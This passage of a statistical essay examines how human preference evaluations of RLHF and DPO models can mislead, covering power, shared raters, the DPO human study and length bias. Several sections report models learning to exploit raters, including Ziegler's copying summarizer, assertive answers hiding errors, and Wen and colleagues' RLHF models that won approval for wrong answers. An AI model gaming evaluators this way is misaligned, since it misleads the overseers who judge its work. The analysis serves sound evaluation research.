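For close comparisons, the method cannot support the conclusion, because it shows only that small samples agree with the 100 articles they came from, and the wrong model may have won on those 100. On the same source, StableLM beat FlanT5 by 54% to 46%. With one vote per article, the interval around that result is about 44% to 64%, so even the full set is too small to show which model people prefer. If the true win rate is 54%, FlanT5 would win on about a quarter of new 50-article samples. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the win rate varied considerably between small samples, so 50 articles would be too few to estimate reliably how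 much a model has improved.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Suppose preference tuning gives a model a true win rate of 56% over its predecessor, and the developer collects 100 judgments. The result will be significant only if the tuned model wins at least about 60 of them, which happens about 22% of the time. In the other 78% of such studies, the developer would find no significant difference even though raters do prefer the tuned model.

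An even split can hide a real gain. If each model wins 100 of 200 judgments, the 95% confidence interval is 43% to 57%, so either model could still be better by six points. To support a claim that two models are equally good, the whole interval has to lie within a range of win rates that the developer considers negligibly different from 50%. If that range is 48% to 52%, this takes about 2,400 judgments, even when the observed win rate is exactly 50%.

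The same reasoning applies to InstructGPT, which did not significantly improve on violent or sexual content. Such content was so rare that a real change would have been hard to detect.

Lee recommends reporting inconclusive results from small studies as underpowered, which is good advice. Lee also argues that a human evaluation should not count as reliable evidence for or against an improvement unless someone has shown that the evaluation could detect it. This requirement is too strict for large effects. If a model wins 85 of 100 independent judgments, the result is convincing even if nobody calculated the power beforehand.

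### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

For the same hypothetical model, with its true win rate of 56%, the 22% of 100-judgment studies that find a significant gain overstate it. A win rate below 60% would not be significant with 100 judgments, so all of these studies observed at least 60%. Their average is about 63%, which is 13 points above 50%, while the true win rate is only 6 points above. With 731 judgments, the average significant result would be only about 0.4 points too high.

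Each small study in this example is unbiased, and the average over all of them, significant or not, is still 56%. The exaggeration comes from selection, so it is worst where developers announce only significant gains.

Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, all equal in quality to the old one, and compares each with the old one using a separate set of 100 judgments. The highest of the five win rates will average about 56%, purely by chance. Testing the chosen version again with new judgments would remove this bias.

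### When judgments share a rater or an item

All of these calculations assume that judgments are independent, but one person usually judges many pairs of answers, and sometimes several people judge the same pair. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike judgments are when they share a rater or a pair. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two judgments and 1 if they are always identical.

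In side-by-side votes, differences in raters' taste can cause such a correlation, but differences in severity do not, because a severe rater is severe on both summaries. If one person likes short summaries and another likes complete ones, the tuned model's win rate might be 70% with the first and 50% with the second. For votes, ρ is the variance of these personal win rates divided by p(1 − p). Personal win rates with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 50% give ρ = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04.

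The effect on precision follows from adding up one rater's votes. If a rater gives m votes, each with variance σ², the variance of their total contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

variance of total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent votes would give mσ². The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative. Suppose a developer has 500 judgments and ρ is 0.04:

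| Raters | Judgments each | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.00 | 500 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.96 | 255 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.96 | 101 | 9.8 |

A correlation that sounds negligible thus more than doubles the margin of error when only five people do the rating. More work from the same five people would help very little. However many judgments they gave, the total would never be worth more than 5/0.04 = 125 independent ones. (This matters only if the developer wants to draw conclusions about people in general. For a claim about what these five people prefer, their tastes are part of the answer.)

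Lee reports that correlation made almost no difference on Arena, but the test covered only correlation between votes on the same prompt, not between votes by the same person. For a given pair of models, over 99.9% of prompts appeared just once, so there were almost no same-prompt votes to correlate.

Lee also calculated the effect of a slight correlation among all the judgments in a study, which might arise if every rater came from the same team. With ρ at only 0.001, no number of judgments can provide more information than 1,000 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1,051 that Lee gives for a margin of 0.05. A team whose shared taste differs by a point or two from everyone else's could therefore make it impossible to establish a five-point margin reliably.

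#### What happens when the analysis ignores shared raters

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used simulations to measure this problem. They started from real ratings, including safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. From these they built two artificial models. The first model's labels followed the human ratings, and the second's did too, except that the researchers randomly altered 30% of them. The first model is better by construction, so a statistical test should find a difference.

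The researchers ran the test in two ways. In one, they drew raters at random and kept each rater's ratings together across conversations. In the other, they drew a new set of raters for each conversation, treating ratings of different conversations as independent. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when they kept raters together and 0.019 when they did not, so ignoring the shared raters made the evidence look stronger than it was.

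The discrepancy was more serious when the two models were more similar. With 20% of the labels altered, the analysis that ignored shared raters found a significant difference in accuracy at 25,000 ratings, while the analysis that kept raters together did not find one even at 50,000.

In another dataset, groups of people labelled social media comments for toxicity, with everyone in a group labelling the same batch of 20. Keeping these batches intact increased the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 1,000 on some measures and from 500 to 2,500 on others. These increases are rough because the researchers tried only a few sample sizes, with none between 1,000 and 2,500.

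The effect is probably smaller for side-by-side preferences. Part of the correlation in safety and toxicity ratings arises because some raters are harsher than others, and paired votes remove that difference. Randomly altered labels are also a crude stand-in for a real difference between chat models. But the error should be in the same direction wherever raters differ in taste and each judges many answers.

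### Auditing the DPO human study

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, on summaries of Reddit posts. For their main results, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, each at its best temperature.

The human study had the narrower stated aim of checking whether GPT-4 is a reliable judge. Volunteers compared summaries from three systems with those from "greedy" PPO, which runs at a temperature of 0. The table's win rates are for the system in each column against greedy PPO. The intervals assume independent judgments.

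| | DPO | SFT model | PPO at high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, human judges | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| 95% interval | 52–64% | 34–52% | 12–22% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with prompt asking for concision | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | – | 87% |

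#### How many people judged each matchup

The counts of 272, 122 and 199 that the DPO paper labels "respondents" are counts of judgments. The study had 25 volunteers, who each judged 25 pairs of summaries. One finished too late for the analysis, which leaves 24 people and 600 judgments, or 593 after the researchers dropped a few ties.

The paper does not say how many people worked on each matchup, but the counts suggest that each person judged only one. Before the researchers dropped ties, there were 275 judgments for DPO, 125 for the SFT model and 200 for PPO at high temperature. At 25 judgments per person, that makes 11, 5 and 8 people, or 24 in total. The missing volunteer's 25 judgments were all missing from the DPO matchup, which fits the same pattern. A screenshot of one survey also shows a title with an encoded label that begins "dpo_temp0" when decoded, so that survey was apparently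 about DPO alone.

If this inference is right, the 58% for DPO reflects the tastes of about 11 people. They were Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly in computer science. Some may have known the researchers, but the survey labeled the summaries only A and B, and a short summary probably reveals little about the method that produced it.

#### The interval around 58%

If the 272 judgments were independent, the standard error would be √(0.58 × 0.42/272) = 3.0 points and the interval would be 52.1% to 63.9%, so DPO's lead would be significant.

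Two people judged most of the pairs, however, and the second judgment partly repeats the first. If their votes were unrelated, they would agree 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time. They agreed 65% of the time, which is 28% of the way from 51% to perfect agreement, so the correlation within items is about 0.28. With two judgments per item, the design effect is 1.28 and the interval widens slightly to between 51.4% and 64.6%, with DPO still ahead.

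Each person also judged about 25 pairs. Adding a correlation within raters gives approximately

design effect ≈ 1 + 0.28 + 23.7 × correlation within raters

The lower limit reaches 50% when the standard error is 4.1 points, which requires a design effect of 1.86 and a correlation within raters of about 0.025. At that correlation, personal win rates would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so roughly two thirds of people would favour DPO between 50% and 66% of the time. Differences in taste of that size seem quite likely, but they would be hard to see in the data. With only 25 votes each, people's observed win rates would vary by about 10 points even if their tastes were identical.

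The multiplier of 1.96 is too small for only 11 raters. The standard correction raises it to about 2.23, and then a correlation of less than 0.01 is enough to bring the lower limit to 50%.

The human study is therefore evidence that DPO's summaries are not much worse than PPO's, but it does not establish that people in general prefer them. Even with a within-rater correlation of 0.05 and the larger multiplier, the interval runs from about 48% to 68%. That supports the paper's more cautious claim that DPO matches or improves on the quality of PPO's summaries, but it does not justify treating 58% as a measured advantage. Rafailov and colleagues cite the 58% in their main results as a head-to-head comparison, although they designed the study for another purpose.

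#### The gain over the SFT model

The middle column compares a model before and after preference tuning, since PPO started from the same SFT model. People preferred greedy PPO 57% of the time, with an interval of 48% to 66% even if all the judgments were independent. Only five people made those judgments, by the same inference as before. The interval includes 50%, so this part of the study does not show that people preferred the tuned model.

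GPT-4's judgments showed a much larger gain. It chose PPO over the SFT model 73% of the time with the simple prompt and 68% with the prompt asking for concision. The second figure is 11 points higher than the human one, a larger gap than chance would normally produce if the judgments were independent. If those five people were typical, a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have considerably overstated the gain from preference tuning.

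#### Temperature

People preferred greedy samples from the PPO model to samples from the same model at temperature 1.0 in 83% of judgments. This result is secure despite the small number of raters, because the margin is large and pairs of people agreed 87% of the time. Changing the temperature affected the win rate more than replacing the SFT model with PPO or PPO with DPO.

The different temperatures in the main comparison, 0.25 for DPO and 0 for PPO, probably do not explain DPO's lead. The researchers picked settings at which each method did well, and when both ran at a temperature of 0, DPO had a 61% win rate against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO. The number of raters is a much bigger problem than the difference in temperature.

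#### GPT-4 as the judge

Whether GPT-4 preferred DPO or PPO depended on its prompt. DPO won 47% of the time when GPT-4 was asked which summary better covered the most important points, and 54% when it was asked which did so without including unimportant details. With this many comparisons, neither figure is clearly different from 50%.

Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones, which was true for two of the three matchups. They also found that the simple prompt made GPT-4 favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, although the volunteers had answered the simple question. Choosing a prompt this way is reasonable, but it means that the human study helped to select the judge, so the similarity between GPT-4's 54% and the human 58% does not independently confirm either figure.

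The researchers justify using GPT-4 as a judge by pointing out that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgments 70% of the time with the simple prompt and 67% with the other, while two people agreed 65% of the time. Yet with the simple prompt, which had the higher agreement, GPT-4 favoured PPO overall, while people favoured DPO. A judge can agree with people on most individual pairs and still get a close comparison wrong, because its disagreements with them may mostly favour one side.

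### Later comparisons of DPO and PPO

Larger studies have since tended to favour PPO, though often by a small margin. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama-2-7B with both methods on about 170,000 human comparisons of chat answers. Four people then judged each pair of answers from the two models. They preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29%, with 26% ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives PPO a 58% win rate over DPO, the same rate the DPO paper reported for DPO over PPO.

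The two results need not conflict, because one is about chat answers and the other is about summaries written by a different model. The human study by Xu and colleagues is also hard to assess because they do not say how many pairs people judged. They used 100 queries when GPT-4 was the judge. If people judged answers to the same 100 queries, the margin of error could be as much as eight points, and PPO's lead would also be only borderline significant.

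Their other results are clearer. On difficult programming contest problems, where test cases decide whether an answer is right, the SFT model solved 15.2%, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model none. For each problem, a model could submit ten programs chosen from 1,000 attempts. An iterative version of DPO, which trains on the model's own recent answers, reached 3.2%.

Xu and colleagues also found that PPO's performance depends on its setup. On introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO reduced the share solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. After the researchers normalised the training signal, used larger batches and let the reference model change gradually, PPO raised the share to 44.4%. This suggests that some comparisons in which DPO won may have used a poor version of PPO. A poor version of PPO is less likely to explain the result for summaries, because the same improvements raised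 a separate reward model's score for chat answers only from 0.706 to 0.718.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made the most controlled comparison. They started from one 13-billion-parameter SFT model and trained it separately with DPO and PPO on the same preference data, repeating this for five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks, a small but statistically significant difference. Its overall score was higher with all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

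| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The lead in coding appeared with every dataset, but the lead in safety came almost entirely from one, a set of Chatbot Arena votes. Training on those votes made both models less safe, and the DPO model more so. With the other four datasets, the two methods produced about equally safe models.

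The choice of data affected scores more than the choice of method. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets, and the SFT model scored 56.8 before any preference tuning. A developer who changed the data and the method together could easily credit the method with a gain that came from the data.

A later review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), calls the evidence on PPO and DPO "nuanced" and cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. Their figures do not support this very well, because PPO's lead with their best dataset was 1.2 points, as large as with any other. The review's claim that better data helped more than switching from DPO to PPO is better supported.

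Ivison and colleagues used no human raters, so their results do not show whether people would notice a difference between the two methods. The methods' instruction-following scores, which come closest to what people rate in chat, were nearly equal. If the true preference margin is as small as two or three points, detecting it would take several thousand independent judgments, many times more than the 272 in the original study.

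## Longer and more persuasive answers after tuning

Preference tuning often makes a model's answers longer, more confident and more heavily formatted. Raters may reward these changes even if the answers are no more accurate or useful. Comparing answers side by side does not remove this bias.

### When length is part of quality

As with bold text, whether a preference for longer answers is a bias depends on what the developer claims. Suppose an untuned model writes 30-word summaries and a tuned model writes 40-word ones, and raters prefer the longer summaries because they leave out less. Length is a confound if the developer claims that the tuned model is better at choosing what to include, since almost any model can include more in ten extra words.

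A simpler change than tuning may produce the same gain. If raters like the untuned model's summaries as much as the tuned model's when the prompt asks for 40 words, then tuning only made the summaries longer, which the prompt could have done with much less work.

Raters may also treat length as a sign of thoroughness without checking what the extra words add. Their preference would be sincere, but it would be weak evidence that the longer summary is more useful.

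### Length in OpenAI's summarization study

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much of its models' gain came from length. The OpenAI team trained models to summarize Reddit posts, first by imitating summaries the posters had written and then with RLHF. Labelers compared each model's summaries with the posters' own, and preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time and those of a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. By the Elo formula, the small model would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the large one.

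The team's comparison of two models of equal size is better evidence about RLHF, because the larger model is not the "before" version of the smaller one. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. The team estimated that this would fall to about 65% if the summaries were equally long. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and the SFT model of the same size, so most of the apparent gain from RLHF remains after accounting for length.

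Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The larger RLHF model received the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model. It did better on coverage, accuracy and coherence, with the largest advantage on coverage. Extra length makes good coverage easier, but it also leaves more room for errors, so length probably doesn't explain the gain in accuracy.

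The team also guarded against rater drift. Most batches included some comparisons between SFT summaries and human-written ones, and the labelers' preference between the two stayed about the same throughout the project. The SFT baseline is a weaker point because it learned from whatever Reddit users had written. A fairer test would have trained the baseline on good examples written by labelers, with as many hours spent writing as comparing summaries, but the team considered this too expensive.

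The models probably learned to write longer summaries, within the 48-token limit, because labelers liked them. The reward model may have strengthened this tendency. To test this, researchers had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then checked how often other labelers preferred the edited version and how often the reward model scored it higher. When the edit made a summary longer, each happened about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, labelers still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time.

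### How the length adjustment works

Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. For two summaries A and B, it has the form

log-odds that people prefer A = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + γ × ln(length of A / length of B)

The regression estimates a strength for each model and a single number, γ, for how much people favour the longer summary. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero, and the remaining difference in strength gives the adjusted win rate.

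For example, a win rate of 70% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Suppose the tuned model's summaries are always 20% longer than its rival's and γ is 1.25. Length then contributes 1.25 × ln(1.2) = 0.23. Subtracting that leaves 0.62, which corresponds to a win rate of 65%. (The 20% and the value of γ are hypothetical.)

This calculation assumes that γ is the same for every model, which may be far from true. When the team applied their models to news articles, the average score rose by 0.14 points per 100 extra characters for one set of summaries and by 1.28 points for another. On these articles, the larger RLHF model averaged 175 characters and a score of 5.25, while the SFT model of the same size averaged 127 characters and 4.41. The extra 48 characters explain 22% of the gap in scores at the SFT model's rate of 0.38 points per 100 characters, and half of it at the RLHF model's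 rate of 0.87.

The two models' summaries must also overlap in length. If every tuned summary were longer than every untuned one, the data would include no comparisons at equal length, and the adjusted figure would be an extrapolation. The team reduced this risk by using only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens.

A harder problem is that the regression attributes to length the effects of anything that tends to accompany it. With the news articles, for example, labelers gave an average score of 6.23 to the first three sentences of each article and 5.54 to the summaries published on the news sites. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their score to 5.68, so length seemed to explain four fifths of the gap.

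The researchers then examined 143 of these ratings and found 20 in which the labeler had scored the three sentences at least three points higher than the published summary. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. Excluding the 20 cases would have narrowed the gap by about 0.5 points, nearly as much as the length adjustment did. Much of the apparent preference for length may therefore have been a reasonable dislike of incomplete or unsupported summaries.

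### Adjusting for formatting as well

Arena.ai, the leaderboard that grew out of Chatbot Arena, uses a similar regression to adjust for length, headers, lists and bold text. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which also ranks models by votes, the adjusted ranking has been Arena.ai's default since May 2025. The estimated preference for length can vary between groups of votes. *RSI Arena* reports a coefficient of 0.17 in its first stage and 0.39 in its second, compared with the 0.25 that Arena.ai published in 2024. The intervals around *RSI Arena*'s two estimates overlap, so the difference between them could be chance, but a developer would still be unwise to use a coefficient estimated from other raters' votes.

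It is often unclear which features count as style. *MedArena*, in which clinicians compare models, counts the presence of citations as a style feature. But a doctor might well prefer an answer with citations because it is easier to check, and adjusting for citations would then discount part of the answer's real value.

When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French Compar:IA votes for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. Bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning under this full adjustment, and 20% higher odds when they adjusted only for formatting. Because long answers tend to contain more bold text, it is impossible to determine from the votes exactly how much each feature contributes.

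Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting the voters' ranking of models for formatting slightly lowered its correlation with all seven capability benchmarks they used, although none of these differences was statistically clear. The full adjustment lowered the correlation with six of the seven. If voters' taste for style were purely a bias, removing it should have raised these correlations. Capable models may format their answers more, in which case the adjustment removes some of the evidence that they are capable.

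Other results in the same study suggest that some of this preference is superficial. In the fullest analysis, bold text was associated with about 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3% when they voted after a longer conversation. People may care less about appearance once they have tried to use the answers. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right for before-and-after comparisons too.

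### When labelers and researchers want different things

Labelers can also reward a feature the researchers never meant to encourage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports a case from an earlier OpenAI summarization project. Labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time. With 1,024 posts and three labelers for each, the margin of error from sampling posts was about one percentage point.

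This result worried the researchers, who found that the model had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the tuned model's summaries 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

The labelers had some reason to prefer copied sentences. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the tuned model's Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of the supervised model's. But accuracy does not explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying because it was quick to do.

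Agreement rates pointed to the same mismatch. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the workforce that had trained it, since training rewards the model for exploiting that workforce's quirks.

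### What agreement with researchers can prove

Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labelers to share the researchers' standards. New labelers judged practice comparisons, and on some of them they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team then answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the labelers who performed worst. OpenAI later managed the InstructGPT labelers similarly. Such close contact may also create demand effects.

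Labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time (the ranges are one standard error). A labeler's choice therefore predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher's did. This is good evidence that the team had fixed the earlier mismatch and that the labelers were trying to do the task they were given.

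The agreement does not show that the researchers' standards were right. Two people will agree if they both always choose the longer summary, or if they both overlook the same false statement. The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but the discussions may have corrected mistakes or only made their opinions more alike.

The 77% figure also comes from an easier setting, in which the same small SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair. These comparisons could not reveal a disagreement about the longer summaries that RLHF produced. In the main evaluations, labelers agreed with the researchers 73 ± 3% of the time. That is still reassuring, but the disagreements may have mostly favoured one model, as with GPT-4 in the DPO study.

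### Confident answers and overlooked errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how well people spot errors. Five models produced 1,500 answers, some in their normal style and others under hidden instructions to be cautious, assertive, simple or complex. One group of crowd workers scored the answers' overall quality. A second group, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, looked for specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

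The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If tuning made a cautious model assertive in this way, a developer who relied on the crowd would report that factual errors had fallen by about two thirds, even though they had roughly doubled.

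The true increase is uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The difference between the crowd's 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance. But the researchers could see each answer's tone and knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also affected length as well as tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

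Even when people notice errors, they may not lower their overall scores much. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared the overall scores from one group of people with the errors found by another. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text lowered it much less.

Assertive answers also received higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may mean that people reward assertiveness, or that good answers strike them as assertive. If people do reward it, preference tuning should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary. It is weak because the two models differ in many other ways, Cohere had also trained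 its model on preference scores, and two of the three researchers worked for Cohere.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) more directly compares a model before and after RLHF. More than 80% of the tuned model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a reported increase of 48%. On a test set called Marketplace, the tuned model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

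### Measuring approval against correct answers

Questions with known answers are the clearest way to check whether raters are rewarding persuasion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and tests determined whether the program worked.

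The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the "general" one on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who check programs tend to try only a few simple cases.

Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers about stories, and ten students judged the programs. They did not know which model had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. The table gives percentages before and after RLHF, except in the first column, which is in percentage points.

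| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved | Evaluators who made more errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 71 |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 76 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 | 90 |

Approval rose in all three settings, although the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first setting, evaluators performed worse than chance after RLHF.

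Approval can rise in this way because it has two sources:

approval = accuracy × share of correct answers approved + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers approved

Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after tuning, and evaluators approve 70% of its correct answers in both cases. If they approve 45% of its wrong answers before tuning and 65% afterwards, overall approval rises from 57.5% to 67.5%. The ten-point gain comes entirely from evaluators approving more wrong answers. Without an answer key, the developer could not distinguish it from a real improvement.

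The human study was careful in several respects. Wen and colleagues measured approval of wrong answers only on questions both models got wrong, so a change in which questions the model missed cannot explain the increase in approval. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and spent about as long on the tuned model's answers as on the untuned model's. During a training phase, the researchers dropped people who were careless or agreed blindly with the model, which should have made the remaining evaluators harder to mislead.

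The increase in errors was statistically significant in all three settings, but only barely in programming (p = 0.049), where the 90% figure represents nine out of ten students. For the stories, evaluators had three minutes per question, but the text was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The results therefore apply best to raters in a hurry, which probably includes many people who vote on chat answers but not experts with time to check.

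### Flaws in the training

In December 2025, Chandna and colleagues, who had set out to build on this work, reported serious problems in its code on the forum LessWrong. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, which left too little information to answer most questions. When they repeated the original training, their models learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

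The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. If the model also lacked the relevant passage, training gave it little incentive to be accurate and a strong incentive to invent plausible evidence.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to a language model that could handle longer texts, and had it explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

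The shortened stories explain only part of the difference. When the critics removed the full story again but kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer language model or the change in the order of reasons and answer must therefore have mattered too, but the critics did not test these separately. They also did not rerun the programming task or the version with the task-specific reward model. About 30% of the programming problems were too long for the training limit, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in that task.

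In a reply published with the critique, the original team defended the setup as realistic. They argued that shortening texts is common in reinforcement learning software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They maintained that the deception was unintended but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

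The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories, because real raters often cannot check a source, but few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about text it has not seen. The critics objected that the original paper never mentioned either choice. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it lists the language model's inputs the same way, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

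The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In the one setting the critics corrected, the training made the model more accurate. The other version of the story task had the same flaws, so there is little reason to trust its original results.

It weakens the findings about the ratings much less. The evaluators had the full story in front of them and judged real answers whose correctness the researchers knew. They approved more of the wrong answers from the tuned model, regardless of why the model wrote them. The human study is therefore still good evidence that approval can rise without a matching gain in accuracy, even with blinding, random assignment and payment for correct verdicts.

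The human study cannot show how often this happens with well-trained models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with the corrected model, so nobody knows how people would have rated it. People might have approved of it more simply because it was right more often, or they might also have approved more of its remaining mistakes, in which case their ratings would still have overstated a real improvement.

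## Published claims about chat models where several problems combine

An evaluation of a complete chat model can have several of these problems at once, and they may push the result in different directions. Three well-known papers are useful test cases. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) evaluates an assistant built at Anthropic. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) compares Meta's Llama 2-Chat with rival models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) tunes one small model three times in succession and reports how much it improved.

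| Question | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2-Chat | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated? | Crowdworkers from the pool that produced the training data | Three annotators per pair of answers | Human evaluators, with crowdworkers labelling safety |
| On which prompts? | Raters' own messages in live chats | About 4,000 saved prompts | Saved prompts, many of them about safety |
| Under which instructions? | Choose the more helpful and honest answer | Choose the more helpful answer that is also safe and honest | Judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately |
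| How many judgments? | Not given with the scores | About 12,500 against ChatGPT | Not given |
| Both models rated at once? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in pairs |
| Before and after tuning? | Yes | No, against rivals | Yes |

Raters always compared two answers to the same prompt, so differences in how harshly they judge cancel out in all three. Most of the remaining doubts concern the prompts, the settings and the conclusions that came from AI judges.

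### Anthropic's assistant

Raters wrote any message they liked, saw two answers and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. To compare two models, the team had each write one of the two answers at every turn. The "before" model was a 52-billion-parameter language model that the team had trained to behave as if its prompt always contained examples of good conversations. This is a fairer baseline than plain GPT-3 was for InstructGPT, because it already includes much of the benefit of good prompting.

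#### From votes to Elo scores

Each choice counted as a win for one model, and the team dropped choices about which the rater was unsure. They then found the Elo scores that made the observed wins most probable. With only two models, this has a simple solution:

lead in Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses) ≈ 174 × ln(wins/losses)

A model with 300 wins and 100 losses therefore leads by 191 points. The number 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. It also converts the reward model's scores into Elo points, so an answer that scores one unit higher should win about 73% of the time. (The win-rate formula in the paper's main text works only if the difference in Elo means the rival's lead. The version in the appendix has the signs the right way round.)

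When three or more models are rated on one Elo scale, their scores have to fit every pairing. Suppose model A beats B, and B beats C, each 88% of the time. Each lead is about 350 points, so A should beat C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that real preferences may not add up this way, and they would expect a smaller gap between A and C. Comparing the first and last models directly is safer than adding up the gaps between successive models.

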